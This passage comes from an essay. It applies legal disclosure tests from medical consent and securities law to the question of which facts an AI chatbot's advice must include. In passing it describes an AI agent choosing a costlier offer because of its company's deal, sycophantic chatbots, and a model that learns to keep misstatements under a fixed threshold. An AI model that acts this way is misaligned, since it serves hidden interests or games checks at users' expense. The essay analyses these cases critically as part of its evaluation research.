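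The Supreme Court abandoned the *Bolam* test for advice about risks. It reasoned that medical training equips doctors to identify an operation's dangers, but not to decide which of them a patient should accept. Under the *Bolam* test, one patient might hear less than another merely because her doctor had less respect for patients' choices.

The court also criticised the idea that a doctor's duty depends on the patient asking specific questions. The Scottish judges had held that Montgomery's worries about her baby's size were too general to oblige her doctor to discuss the risks. But patients who know least about their treatment need the information most and are least able to ask precise questions. The woman taking alprazolam would have no reason to ask about seizures if she had never heard of the risk.

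### The two limbs of the test

The *Montgomery* court combined Lord Scarman's test with an addition from *Rogers*. A risk is material if either of these conditions, or limbs, applies:

- "a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance" to it
- the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to do so

Suppose a throat operation has a small chance of leaving the patient slightly hoarse. Under the reasonable-person limb, the surgeon should tell a professional singer about this risk, because any reasonable singer would want to know. Now suppose the patient is a retired accountant whose life revolves around an amateur choir. Most people in his position might not care much about slight hoarseness, but the surgeon must still mention the risk if she knows, or should know, how much the choir means to him.

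The UK Supreme Court added that the assessment of whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages", although courts and regulators elsewhere have tried to do this. Doctors have to consider the size of a risk, how it would affect the patient's life, how important the expected benefits are to the patient, and what risks the alternatives carry.

The words "should reasonably know" make questions necessary. A surgeon might learn from the medical record that a patient has only one good eye, but records rarely mention that a patient sings in a choir. Unless the accountant mentions his singing, the surgeon has to ask what matters to him. The court therefore described the doctor's advisory role as a dialogue.

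How much a doctor must find out about a patient is disputed. Kwok and colleagues imagine a man in his seventies who needs a hernia repair, which carries a risk of infertility below 0.01%. He wants children with his new partner but is too embarrassed to say so, and the surgeon does not mention the risk because of the patient's age. They think the surgeon would unfairly be liable under the reasonable-person limb, since a reasonable person who wanted children would care about the risk.

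This reading seems too strict. The *Montgomery* court required only reasonable care, and it tied the duty to the patient's needs and circumstances "to the extent that they are or ought to be known to the doctor". But the example shows that a surgeon's liability can depend on whether he should have asked about children. Similarly, a checker that applied the particular-patient limb to a chatbot would have to examine the chatbot's questions as well as the facts it gave. For example, it would have to check whether the chatbot asked the woman taking alprazolam about earlier seizures.

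### What the patient must hear

The cases together produce a short list of topics:

- *The nature of the treatment.* The patient needs to know what the doctor proposes to do and the probable result. This is the oldest requirement, because a surgeon who operates without consent commits battery, the wrong of touching someone without permission.
- *Material risks.* Both limbs of the *Montgomery* test apply here.
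- *Reasonable alternatives.* For Montgomery this meant a caesarean section, along with its own risks.
- *Doing nothing.* The *Canterbury* court required doctors to explain what is likely to happen if the patient remains untreated. In some cases, such as late pregnancy, doing nothing is not an option.

According to Koch, these basic requirements are the same throughout the United States, whichever standard a state uses. The standards differ on how much detail belongs under each topic. A checker could easily confirm that an answer mentions risks and alternatives, but that alone would not show that they are the right ones.

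Doctors may also leave some things out. Under *Canterbury*, they need not mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection after surgery, or dangers that the patient has already discovered. The second exception would cover the chatbot user in an earlier section who knew that stopping alprazolam suddenly can cause seizures. Under *Montgomery*, a patient can also decline to discuss the risks.

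Both courts excuse doctors from discussing risks with an unconscious patient who needs urgent treatment, but what counts as urgent is not always clear. Kwok and colleagues describe a surgeon who is removing an appendix and finds what looks like a cancer nearby. Waiting until the patient wakes up would allow a proper discussion and better preparation, but the delay might worsen her chances.

The most controversial exception allows doctors to withhold information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. The *Canterbury* court warned that, without tight limits, this therapeutic exception "might devour the disclosure rule itself". Doctors cannot use it merely because a patient might refuse the treatment they recommend, which was roughly why Spence and McLellan had stayed silent. A chatbot should probably not use this exception at all, because it depends on a medical judgment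 about how a particular person will react.

### Which alternatives are reasonable

The professional standard returned to British law through the interpretation of "reasonable" in "reasonable alternatives". The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned a man who went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and nobody had clearly diagnosed pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after leaving hospital, and the recorded cause of death included pericarditis. His family argued that the cardiologist should have told him about the drugs, and that a court should decide which alternatives are reasonable by what would matter to a patient.

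The Supreme Court disagreed and applied the *Bolam* test to this part of the duty. Suppose six treatments exist for a condition and a cardiologist regards only two as reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view, she need not mention the other four, even if other responsible doctors would recommend them all. She must still explain the benefits and material risks of the two.

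The court worried that the family's approach would confuse patients, encourage defensive medicine and force doctors to describe treatments they considered inappropriate. *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, an academic commentary, notes that the judges also considered their own approach consistent with *Montgomery*. *Disappointingly clinical*, another commentary, disagrees and argues that the decision could undo much of the progress made since *Montgomery*.

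Some expert filter seems unavoidable, because otherwise every remedy that someone has tried could belong on the list. The critics are still right that patients cannot choose a treatment nobody mentions. The D.C. Circuit had already made a similar division in *Canterbury*, where doctors normally have to give evidence about what the risks are, but jurors can judge without expert help whether those risks matter to a patient's decision. A checker would likewise need a candidate list from medical experts before it could apply the reasonable patient test. After *McCulloch*, two cardiologists could give the same patient different lists of alternatives that are both legally complete.

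### When the omission must have changed the choice

A patient who proves that a doctor left out a material risk may still lose the case. Under *Canterbury*, the patient must also show that the risk occurred and caused harm, and that disclosure would have led to a different decision. Lawyers call this last requirement decision causation.

The D.C. Circuit judged decision causation by what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done. It did not want to rely on the patient's own account, because injured patients may sincerely but wrongly believe they would have refused the treatment. Almost every US state now uses this objective approach, according to Koch.

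The *Montgomery* judges asked what Nadine Montgomery herself would have done. The trial judge had found that she would still have chosen a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court overturned this finding, partly because he had overlooked McLellan's testimony that Montgomery "would have no doubt requested a caesarean section" if she had known. The trial judge had also asked how Montgomery would have reacted to the tiny risk of grave injury, but the relevant risk was the much larger one of shoulder dystocia.

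Causation helps a court decide who should receive compensation, but it would be a poor test of what advice should contain. The *Canterbury* court expressly rejected the view that doctors need to disclose only the risks that would make a patient refuse. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise held that a fact can be material even if it would not have changed a shareholder's vote. A completeness check can therefore ignore whether the missing fact would have changed the decision.

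### Time, uncertainty and hindsight

The *Montgomery* judges anticipated several objections. One was that doctors may lack time to discuss every important risk. The court replied that professional guidance had long required similar conversations, and that a legal duty would make even hurried doctors pause. Another was that doctors may practise defensively to avoid lawsuits. The court suggested that patients who understand and accept a risk may be less likely to sue. It conceded that the outcome of lawsuits would be harder to predict without the *Bolam* test, but considered this acceptable for the sake of respecting patients.

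Kwok and colleagues find the reply about time inadequate. They imagine a patient who accepts the risks of having a lung removed but keeps asking whether the blood test beforehand will leave a needle mark on his arm. Other patients are waiting, and the doctor has to stop somewhere without knowing whether a court would later approve. This objection is weaker for AI advice because a chatbot doesn't keep other people waiting, although its users still have limited patience for long answers. The loss of predictability is a more serious problem for a completeness check.

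### Disclosure or comprehension

Koch objects to the focus on disclosure because a doctor can recite every material risk to a patient who understands none of them, and because fear of lawsuits encourages doctors to recite too much. She cites Fleishman and Garcia, who found that skin-surgery patients could recall only 26.5% of the risks twenty minutes after the consent discussion. Cheung and Sandramouli found that 61% of cataract patients who had agreed to surgery did not know what a cataract was, and 43% believed the surgery was free of risk. Normahani and colleagues report that 71 surveyed patients waiting for surgery on a neck artery gave estimates of the risk of stroke ranging from 0 to 65%, when the actual figure was 2%.

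Patients can weigh a fact and then forget it, so poor recall does not prove that they failed to understand at the time. But twenty minutes is a short time to forget something, and someone who thinks an operation is free of risk has clearly missed something essential.

Koch would keep the existing duty to disclose and also require that the individual patient actually understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. Doctors would have to assess and record this understanding before treatment, for instance by asking patients to explain the information in their own words. The *Montgomery* court had already moved partly in this direction when it said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information".

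Gopal Sreenivasan, a philosopher whom Koch cites, accepts that disclosure is meant to help people understand, but denies that consent is valid only if they do. Koch's requirement could also make doctors liable for misunderstandings they had tried hard to prevent. Even so, her evidence shows a limit of any completeness check applied only to the advice. If the chatbot had mentioned seizures in the middle of a long list of side effects, the reply would have passed the check, and the woman might still have thrown her tablets away. The chatbot could have found this out by asking her how she planned to stop taking them.

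## Turning the legal tests into a specification for AI advice

Neither legal test includes instructions that a program could follow. Researchers have proposed several ways to apply legal duties to AI systems, but few address what AI advice should contain.

### Legal standards as instructions

An early proposal was to give an AI system a legal standard as one of its goals. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, imagined an investor who tells an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and the adviser takes enormous risks with her money. The designers change the goal to maximising the chance of a comfortable minimum, and the adviser makes her rich on paper, with assets she cannot sell without destroying their value. Since nobody could list every such failure in advance, Nay proposed that she add the words "serve as a fiduciary to me". A fiduciary is someone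 with a legal duty to act in another person's interests, such as a trustee.

Nay's argument rests on an analogy with contracts. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every situation, so the law fills the gaps with terms such as "material", "reasonable" and "fiduciary", whose meaning courts have worked out case by case. Nay hoped that a language model could learn this meaning from the courts' opinions and apply it to unforeseen situations. Kaplow observed that standards take people more work to apply than rules do. Nay thought the reverse would be true of AI, because teaching a system a standard takes a lot of work but using it afterwards takes little. If the system predicted a court's view correctly, it would also solve the problem of timing, because it would not have to wait for the court to rule.

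Even rules leave room for interpretation when someone has to program them. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers independently wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets issued varied significantly.

To test language models on fiduciary duty, Nay started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of that duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model broke these opinions into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. Just over 500 opinions passed a final check for relevance. Nay then gave the same model and others only the situation and the action, and had them predict whether the court's view was positive or negative. In one step labeled negative, a bank left members of its staff retirement plan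 in funds that cost more than others with identical services.

An OpenAI model from 2020 was right 27% of the time, and two later ones scored 73% and 78%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The oldest model may have scored lower partly because it could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct. The best model had produced the labels used for scoring, and paralegals had not yet reviewed them.

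All three models are now obsolete, but using newer ones would not fix the test's main limitation for completeness checks. Each step's description already stated whatever the fiduciary had failed to do. A model told that a bank did not monitor its plan's investments only has to judge the failure, whereas a completeness check would first have to find it.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field that has since grown around such ideas. Some researchers want AI systems to comply with the law. Others want to borrow judges' methods of interpretation, or to model the relationship between an AI system and its user on legal relationships. According to the survey, existing evaluations mostly measure how well models do legal work, and rarely whether they comply with the law while doing other tasks.

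In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested whether AI systems comply with duties from agency law, the law on people who act for others. The systems negotiated refunds, bills and sales for simulated people in 1,435 scenarios, and a program checked the logs for breaches. Of the agreements that 17 models reached, 48% breached at least one duty. But Liu narrows the duty of candour to making no false factual claims on the person's behalf, and the automatic check covers only whether the system asks the person to approve an amount that the other side has not offered. A system would therefore pass even if it failed to mention that a refund was only store credit.

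Liu's program does detect one kind of omission, which is failing to show the other side a useful document, such as a receipt. It can do this because the scenario lists the documents that exist, but a real question about a fund or a drug includes no such list.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains AI systems to protect the private information of the people they represent, but it leaves out cases where the law requires disclosure to someone else, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. The paper describes a test set of compulsory disclosures as necessary but separate work, because evaluating them requires legal answers specific to each field.

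### Facts in the advice and facts about the adviser

A duty to disclose can cover both facts that belong in the advice, such as a fund's fee, and facts about the adviser, such as who pays the company behind a chatbot. Proposals to make AI systems act as fiduciaries mostly concern the adviser.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, offer a procedure for designing or auditing such a system. Applied to a chatbot that gives investment advice, its six steps would be:

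1. *Context.* Establish the setting and its rules, here those of investment advice.
2. *Identification.* Decide whose interests the chatbot serves, such as the user's and not the advertisers'.
3. *Assessment.* Work out what those interests are, from data about users or from a legal standard.
4. *Aggregation.* Decide how to combine the interests of different users when they conflict.
5. *Loyalty.* Check that the chatbot serves those interests.
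6. *Care.* Check that it is as prudent as the setting demands.

The assessment step can use the legal standard of a reasonable person instead of guesses about each individual. The duty to disclose, which is part of the duty of loyalty, requires a fiduciary to reveal relevant facts, especially about conflicts of interest, but Benthall and Shekman give no test of relevance. They consider their procedure "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law, which is still unsettled.

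Benthall and Shekman also describe two interpretations of loyalty that would lead to different answers. Suppose a user asks only how to buy a certain fund. If loyalty means obedience, the chatbot can simply explain the steps. If it means serving the user's best interests, the interpretation they adopt, the chatbot may also have to mention that she might not get her money back when she needs it.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) proposes a duty of candour, which requires a developer to disclose "material facts the beneficiary needs to know to protect her interests". Nearly all of Lange's examples are facts about the system, such as changes to the model, its persona or its memory, even though the wording sounds like a test of what advice should include. Someone who has relied on an AI tutor for months should be told about such changes in advance, with reasons.

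The exception is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Lange argues that a warning at sign-up is not enough, because users forget it or assume it does not apply to the current conversation. The system therefore has to be candid in the conversation itself. A chatbot that praised a user's choice of fund and left out the fund's drawbacks would presumably breach this duty, but Lange does not explain how to decide which drawbacks it should have mentioned.

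Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests that a chatbot should disclose a conflict of interest if a reasonable person would consider the chatbot compromised. For example, a chatbot whose owner has taken funding from payday lenders should disclose the funding when a user asks about small-business loans. Erickson admits that no universal standard exists for what to disclose.

An adviser's conflict of interest can also lead it to leave something out of its advice. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI system finds it at $450 and at $425, but chooses the $450 offer because its company has a deal with that seller. Disclosing the deal would put the user on guard, but she still wouldn't know that she could have paid $25 less.

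*Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains the duty in US agency law that comes closest to an inclusion criterion for advice. A human agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the client would want or that are material to the agent's task. The duty covers what the agent knows or should know, but it is unclear what either means for an AI system. A model might describe the seizure risk of alprazolam when asked about it directly, yet omit it when asked about stopping the drug. One practical solution would be to treat a fact as known if the model can state it when asked directly.

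### The tests as formulas

The court decisions allow a more exact version of the tests than any of these proposals, although no court has adopted one. Let *f* be a fact that an answer could contain, *M* the total mix of information the recipient already has, and *r* a reasonable recipient. The reasonable investor test then becomes:

Include *f* if P(*r* finds *f* important | *M*) > θ

P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and θ (theta) is a threshold between 0 and 1 that represents the Supreme Court's "substantial likelihood". If θ is 0.5 and the probability is 0.7, the answer must include the fact. Someone also has to set a second threshold, for how much weight makes a fact "important".

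The probability could mean either the share of reasonable investors who would find the fact important or a judge's confidence that a single ideal investor would. Suppose 30% of reasonable investors care strongly whether a fund lends to arms manufacturers. The probability is 0.3 in the first sense, but a judge might be almost certain that the ideal investor would care, or that he would not. Surveys can measure the share, but they provide only indirect evidence about an ideal investor.

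For the reasonable patient test in its *Montgomery* form, let *s* be a reasonable person in the patient's position, and let *k* be this particular patient, as far as the doctor knows or should know them:

Include *f* if P(*s* finds *f* important | *M*) > θ, or if P(*k* finds *f* important | *M*) > θ

For events that may never happen, let *p* be the probability of the event and *m* its magnitude, measured here as a cost in dollars. The threshold τ (tau) is also in dollars:

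Include *f* if *p* × *m* > τ

This goes further than the courts, which balance probability against magnitude without multiplying them. Multiplying them also gives a 10% chance of losing $4,000 the same weight as a certain loss of $400, although someone who could not afford to lose $4,000 would consider the first worse.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are fictional. A user with $20,000 asks a chatbot about a private credit fund, which pools investors' money and lends it to companies. The chatbot accurately describes the fund's loans and past returns but omits three facts. The fund may suspend redemptions, which would prevent investors from withdrawing their money. It charges a yearly fee of 1%. It may also make a trivial administrative change that would inconvenience the user somewhat. The table shows the expected cost of each over the next year, and whether the chatbot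 had to mention it under a threshold of $100 or $300.

| Omitted fact | Chance | Cost | Expected cost | $100 threshold | $300 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended redemptions | 10% | $4,000 | $400 | Include | Include |
| Yearly fee | Certain | $200 | $200 | Include | Leave out |
| Administrative change | 1% | $500 | $5 | Leave out | Leave out |

The result also depends on how someone divides the facts. Suppose the fund might suspend redemptions either because too many investors want to leave or because borrowers default, with a 5% chance of each. If these count as separate items, each has an expected cost of $200, which is below the $300 threshold, so the chatbot would not have to mention suspensions. A similar problem arose in *Montgomery*, where the size of the risk depended on which event the judges counted. A checker could add the expected costs of items that have the same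 effect on the user, but someone would have to decide which items belong together.

Now suppose the $20,000 is the user's emergency fund. If she lost her job during a suspension, she might have to borrow at high interest or miss her rent. If this raised the cost of a suspension to $10,000, its expected cost would be $1,000, far above both thresholds. The fee would still be $200, but that matters more to someone with no other savings, so $300 might be too high a threshold. She would also need to know that an ordinary savings account would keep her money available. That fact was not among the original three, so her circumstances change the list of candidate facts as well as the costs.

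### Why the value of information is narrower

Decision theory has its own measure of whether a fact is worth knowing. The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning the answer to a question before choosing:

V = E[maxₐ U(*a*, *x*)] − maxₐ E[U(*a*, *x*)]

In this formula, *a* is an action the person could take, *x* is a possible answer to the question, and U is how good the result would be for that person. E is the average over possible answers, weighted by their probability given *M*, and maxₐ means choosing the best action. The first term is the average result if the person learns the answer before choosing, and the second is the average result if they choose without knowing it. If the same action is best whatever the answer is, the two terms are equal and V is zero.

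An adviser who already knows the answer can skip the averaging and compare what the user would choose with and without the fact. Suppose again that the user has other savings, and that she expects to be $500 better off in the fund than in a savings account. Learning only about suspensions would reduce this advantage to $100, and learning only about the fee would reduce it to $300. In both cases she would still choose the fund, so neither fact has any value by itself. If she learned both, she would expect to be $100 worse off in the fund and would choose the savings account.

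A checker that tested each fact separately by this method would pass an answer that omitted both facts, and the user would make the worse choice. *TSC* is broader, because a fact can be material under it without changing the vote. A possible cost of $400 would probably have actual significance for someone who expects to gain $500. But a simple threshold can fail here too. With a threshold of $300, the chatbot would mention suspensions and omit the fee, and the user would still choose the fund.

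The value of information also depends on which actions the checker considers. If the user could put $15,000 in the fund and keep $5,000 in the bank, learning about suspensions alone might well change what she does. To apply the formula, a checker would have to know all her realistic options and how much she values the result of each. The legal tests require less, but they still leave the threshold, the recipient's situation, the total mix and the candidate list unknown.

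### Threshold, situation and total mix

A developer could choose a threshold by considering how much an extra fact distracts the reader from the others. Suppose each additional fact makes the user 2% less likely to take in each of the others. If an answer already mentions suspensions and the fee, which have a combined expected cost of $600, adding the administrative change would reveal $5 in expected costs but hide an average of $12. This calculation quantifies the Supreme Court's worry about an avalanche of trivial information. The 2% is also fictional, however, and the true figure surely varies between readers, so a developer would have to measure it.

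The recipient's situation is easier to discover, because a chatbot can ask about it. Asking "Might you need this money in the next year?" would reveal most of what matters about the emergency fund. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes obliges agents to seek clarification from the people they act for. But users will answer only a limited number of questions, and deciding which questions a checker should require is much like deciding which facts it should require.

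The total mix was relatively easy to establish in *TSC* because all the shareholders had received the same proxy statement, whereas chatbot users have read different things. Mentioning the fund's fee adds little for a user who has studied the fact sheet, but it may be new information for one who has only seen an advertisement. A cautious checker could assume that the user knows only what appears in the conversation. This would catch more omissions, but it would also make answers longer for people who are already well informed.

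### The candidate list

A checker can confirm that an answer contains every material fact on a list, but it can't confirm that the list is complete. For example, if the fund's manager decides what the fund's loans are worth, the reported value of the user's investment may be too high. If nobody puts this on the list, an answer that mentions suspensions and the fee will pass without it. A failed check can still show that an answer is incomplete, as long as the missing item is material.

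The law's usual remedy is a residual clause, which requires disclosure of whatever else is material. This makes the disclosure duty complete but does not help a checker, which would have to find the other material facts before it could tell whether the answer omitted them.

Another remedy is to have several people or models draw up lists and combine them. The overlap between lists can also give a rough estimate of how much is missing, by the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one reviewer lists ten material facts, another lists eight, and four appear on both. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's facts. If that reviewer's eight facts are also 40% of all the material facts, there are about 20 in total. The lists together contain 14, so about six are still missing.

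This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all the facts are equally easy to find. Language models trained on similar text probably overlook similar things. If the two lists had seven facts in common, the same calculation would estimate a total of about 11, the number of facts already on the combined list. That list would look complete even if both models had overlooked the manager's power to value the loans.

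### The case for using the tests anyway

Other ways to measure completeness also have the candidate-list problem. The GAMUT and NOHARM benchmarks, for example, rely on lists that people and models drew up. The legal tests at least give a reason for listing a fact, which is that it matters to the person deciding. They also give users and regulators something specific to dispute. A user could object that a $300 threshold is too high for someone with $20,000, but it would be hard to object to an instruction to be "comprehensive".

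The exact threshold often makes no difference. In the example, the chatbot must mention suspensions and can omit the administrative change under either threshold. Only whether it must mention the fee depends on the choice. A seizure warning for someone about to stop taking alprazolam would probably pass any reasonable threshold. A checker could therefore decide the clear cases automatically and send the others to human reviewers, at least when a developer is testing a model before release.

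A checker that catches only some omissions is still useful, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the answer is complete. Kolt and colleagues similarly regard compliance with the law as a lower bound, to which developers can add other requirements. They also point out that the law becomes more complete over time, as courts settle new disputes and later courts follow their decisions. A candidate list could grow in the same way. If a user lost money because a fund's manager had overvalued its loans, the developer could add that risk to the list for all such funds, although this would not help the first user.

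## Attempts by regulators and courts to replace the tests with lists and numbers

Regulators and courts have often tried to settle in advance the two hardest parts of a completeness check, the candidate list and the threshold. They have written lists of facts that companies and doctors must disclose, and they have considered cut-offs such as 5% of a company's earnings or a 1% risk of harm. Most of the lists are still in use, while the numbers mostly serve as a first step in making a judgment.

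### Required items in company filings

Regulation S-K is the SEC's main list of what public companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Its numbered items cover topics such as a company's business, lawsuits, risks and executive pay. Some contain rules that take little judgment to apply. Item 404, for instance, requires most companies to disclose deals with their insiders only above $120,000. But the insider must also have a "material" interest in the deal, so part of the item is still a standard.

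Form 8-K lists events that a company must generally report within four business days, as freewritings.law's *What's the Deal?* (2022) explains. *Business Beats Basics* (2024), a guide to these filings, gives examples including bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the departure of a top executive. A company can tell whether it has changed its auditor without considering what a reasonable investor would find important. Other events must be reported only if they are material, such as signing a material contract outside the ordinary course of business. Managers have a few days to decide whether such an event is material, and courts can spend years reviewing that decision.

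The SEC recognised this problem when it expanded the form in 2004. For seven items that may need quick judgments about materiality, it kept the standard but added a safe harbor that limits a company's liability for misjudging it. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K*, a company that fails to file because it wrongly decides an event is immaterial does not violate Rule 10b-5, provided it discloses the event in its next periodic report. The safe harbor does not cover misleading statements in a form that the company does file.

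Two catch-all rules supplement the lists. Rule 408 covers registration statements, and Rule 12b-20 covers other statements and reports. Both require a company to add "such further material information, if any, as may be necessary" to keep the required statements from being misleading (eCFR, *§ 230.408 Additional information*; Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.12b–20 Additional information*, 2014).

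These clauses are narrower than a duty to disclose whatever else is material. They cover half-truths in the required statements but not pure omissions, so they are also easier to check.

### Shorter lists and more judgment

Regulation S-K has grown a great deal since 1982, and the SEC is now trying to shrink it. In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the regulation's items elicit "a plethora of undisputably immaterial information" along with what investors need.

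Several law firms have proposed a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit any item on the list that is immaterial to it. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, was sympathetic but warned that an overlay works only if companies use it. He had heard that some keep old disclosures, or copy a competitor's, without considering whether the information matters. *Business Beats Basics* observes that some small companies seem to file a Form 8-K for every press release. Companies are rarely sued for disclosing too much, so allowing them to omit immaterial items may not change much.

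The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which the agency proposed in November, would apply the new approach to executive pay. The SEC's announcement (2026) describes a mixture of rules and standards. The proposal would replace a list of 15 example topics for explaining pay decisions with three required topics. Most companies would report on two executives instead of the five or more they typically report on now. Companies can currently omit an executive's perks, such as private flights, if they total less than $10,000. The proposal would keep a dollar threshold but raise it to $150,000.

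In its client note *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects companies' legal risk to shift from formatting mistakes to material omissions. It says common practice could take many years to develop and may differ between industries. The current rules still apply to companies' 2027 proxy statements. Other proposals, from May 2026, would let companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly, according to *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026), and would extend simpler disclosure to more companies, according to *Disclosure Reform*.

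### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error is immaterial if it changes a figure by less than 5%. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) allows the rule as a first step but not as a substitute for considering the circumstances.

The bulletin describes a hypothetical company whose errors overstate its earnings per share by two cents, or 4%, so the true figure is 50 cents and the reported one is 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, an error small enough to pass the 5% rule would make the company appear to have beaten their forecast by a cent when it had missed it by a cent.

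Hiding a missed forecast is one of nine factors in the bulletin that can make a small error material. Others include turning a loss into a profit, increasing managers' bonuses and concealing an illegal transaction. The list is not exhaustive, and accountants must consider errors both separately and together. The SEC's staff also worried about managers who deliberately keep misstatements just under the threshold. An AI model trained against a fixed cut-off could learn to do much the same without anyone intending it.

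*The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines how companies used this freedom, based on their explanations in response to 108 SEC letters about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In about half of the explanations, the company admitted that its earnings for at least one period were wrong by 23.7% or more. In most of the cases, managers still called the error immaterial, even though it exceeded 5% of earnings.

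Some managers had a good reason to treat errors above 5% of earnings as immaterial. If a company with $1 billion in revenue earns only $1 million in a bad year, an error of $200,000 is 20% of its earnings but only 0.02% of its revenue. Earnings were unusually low or break-even in about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%. But Acito and colleagues found that 17–26% of managers' claims about low earnings were suspect, and the SEC challenged none of them.

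The nine factors did become something like a checklist. Just over half of the explanations mentioned all nine. In about 40%, the company conceded that at least one factor pointed towards materiality but still concluded that the error was immaterial. The SEC challenged about 16% of the explanations. These cases are not typical, because the SEC tends to ask about errors that are not obviously trivial, and the companies had already avoided a formal restatement. Still, the SEC's staff had rejected the 5% rule mainly to stop companies from dismissing small errors, and managers in this sample often used the flexible standard to dismiss large ones. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts nevertheless thought the bulletin had fared well at its 25th anniversary.

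### Statistical significance

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a scientific cut-off for materiality in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx got about 70% of its sales from Zicam, a line of cold remedies that included a nasal gel. Doctors had told Matrixx about users who lost their sense of smell, but the company predicted strong growth without mentioning these reports and later publicly denied any link. After a television programme covered the problem, its share price fell by nearly a quarter.

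Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few of them to be statistically significant. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The Court unanimously rejected this threshold, much as it had rejected a bright line for merger talks in *Basic*. Doctors and drug regulators often act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors may care about it too.

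The threshold would work badly for rare harms, for example. If a drug causes seizures in 1 in 5,000 users, there is about an 82% chance that it will cause none in a trial that gives it to 1,000 people.

The Court also declined to treat every report of an illness as material, since people who take a medicine sometimes fall ill by coincidence. Investors who sue over such reports need something more, which can come from the reports' source, content and context. In Matrixx's case, medical professionals had described more than ten patients, and earlier research had suggested how zinc, an ingredient of Zicam, could damage the sense of smell. Two checkers could easily disagree about whether such evidence is enough.

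### Percentages in medicine

English courts did not adopt either 10% or 1% as the threshold for the risks a doctor must disclose. The 10% figure comes from *Sidaway*, where Lord Bridge mentioned a 10% risk of a stroke as an example, which is easy to mistake for a threshold. The 1% figure is a working rule that has circulated among doctors. In *Pearce v United Bristol Healthcare NHS Trust* (1999), the Court of Appeal declined to define a significant risk by a percentage, although it held that a doctor did not have to mention an extra 0.1–0.2% risk of stillbirth. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon was liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. The risk of blindness in *Rogers* was 1 in 14,000, far below both figures.

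France's highest civil court similarly ruled in 1998 that doctors must disclose serious risks even if they occur only in exceptional cases, according to *What Medical Risks Should Physicians Disclose to their Patients?* (Ciortea, 2017).

A percentage threshold ignores how bad the harm is. A 1% rule would require a surgeon to mention a 30% chance of bruising but not a 0.5% chance of paralysis. It also ignores how small risks add up. Suppose an operation has 20 possible complications, each with an independent 0.5% chance. Under the rule, the surgeon need not mention any of them, but about 9.5% of patients will suffer at least one.

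### The Texas and Louisiana panels

Texas chose lists instead of a percentage. A 1977 law created the Texas Medical Disclosure Panel, which has six doctors and three lawyers. The panel's List A contains procedures that require disclosure and the risks doctors must mention for each. For a hysterectomy, these include sterility, leakage of urine, and injury to the bladder or bowel. List B contains procedures for which doctors need not disclose any risks, and has included tonsillectomy and appendix removal.

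The lists matter because the law attaches presumptions to them, which either side can try to rebut with evidence. If a patient signs a form that contains the List A risks, the court presumes that the doctor disclosed enough. If the doctor leaves them out, the court presumes negligence, although an emergency can excuse the omission. A presumption also favours a doctor who says nothing about the risks of a List B procedure. In *Earle v. Ratliff* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court's examples of how a patient might rebut the presumption of adequate disclosure were a forged signature and a patient who lacked the capacity to sign. If those examples are typical, a patient will rarely succeed by arguing that the list was too short.

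When a procedure is on neither list, the ordinary legal duty applies. In *Peterson v. Shields* (1983), the Texas Supreme Court held that this duty requires doctors to disclose the inherent risks that could influence a reasonable person's decision. The word "could" sets a low threshold, close to the "might" that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*. Texas doctors can therefore have a short, exact list of risks to disclose for some procedures and a broad standard for others. Ciortea counts Texas among the states with a professional standard, but cites a 1980 decision that predates *Peterson*.

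Louisiana later set up a similar panel, but its consent law also includes a list of outcomes. A general consent form must state the known risks, if any, of death, brain damage, paralysis, loss of an organ or limb or of its function, and disfiguring scars. Because the list covers outcomes, it applies even to operations that no panel has considered. It depends on severity and has no minimum probability, which avoids the main problem with a 1% rule. However, the list is vague, and a patient who reads "loss of function of any organ" learns little about what might happen.

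### Certified decision aids

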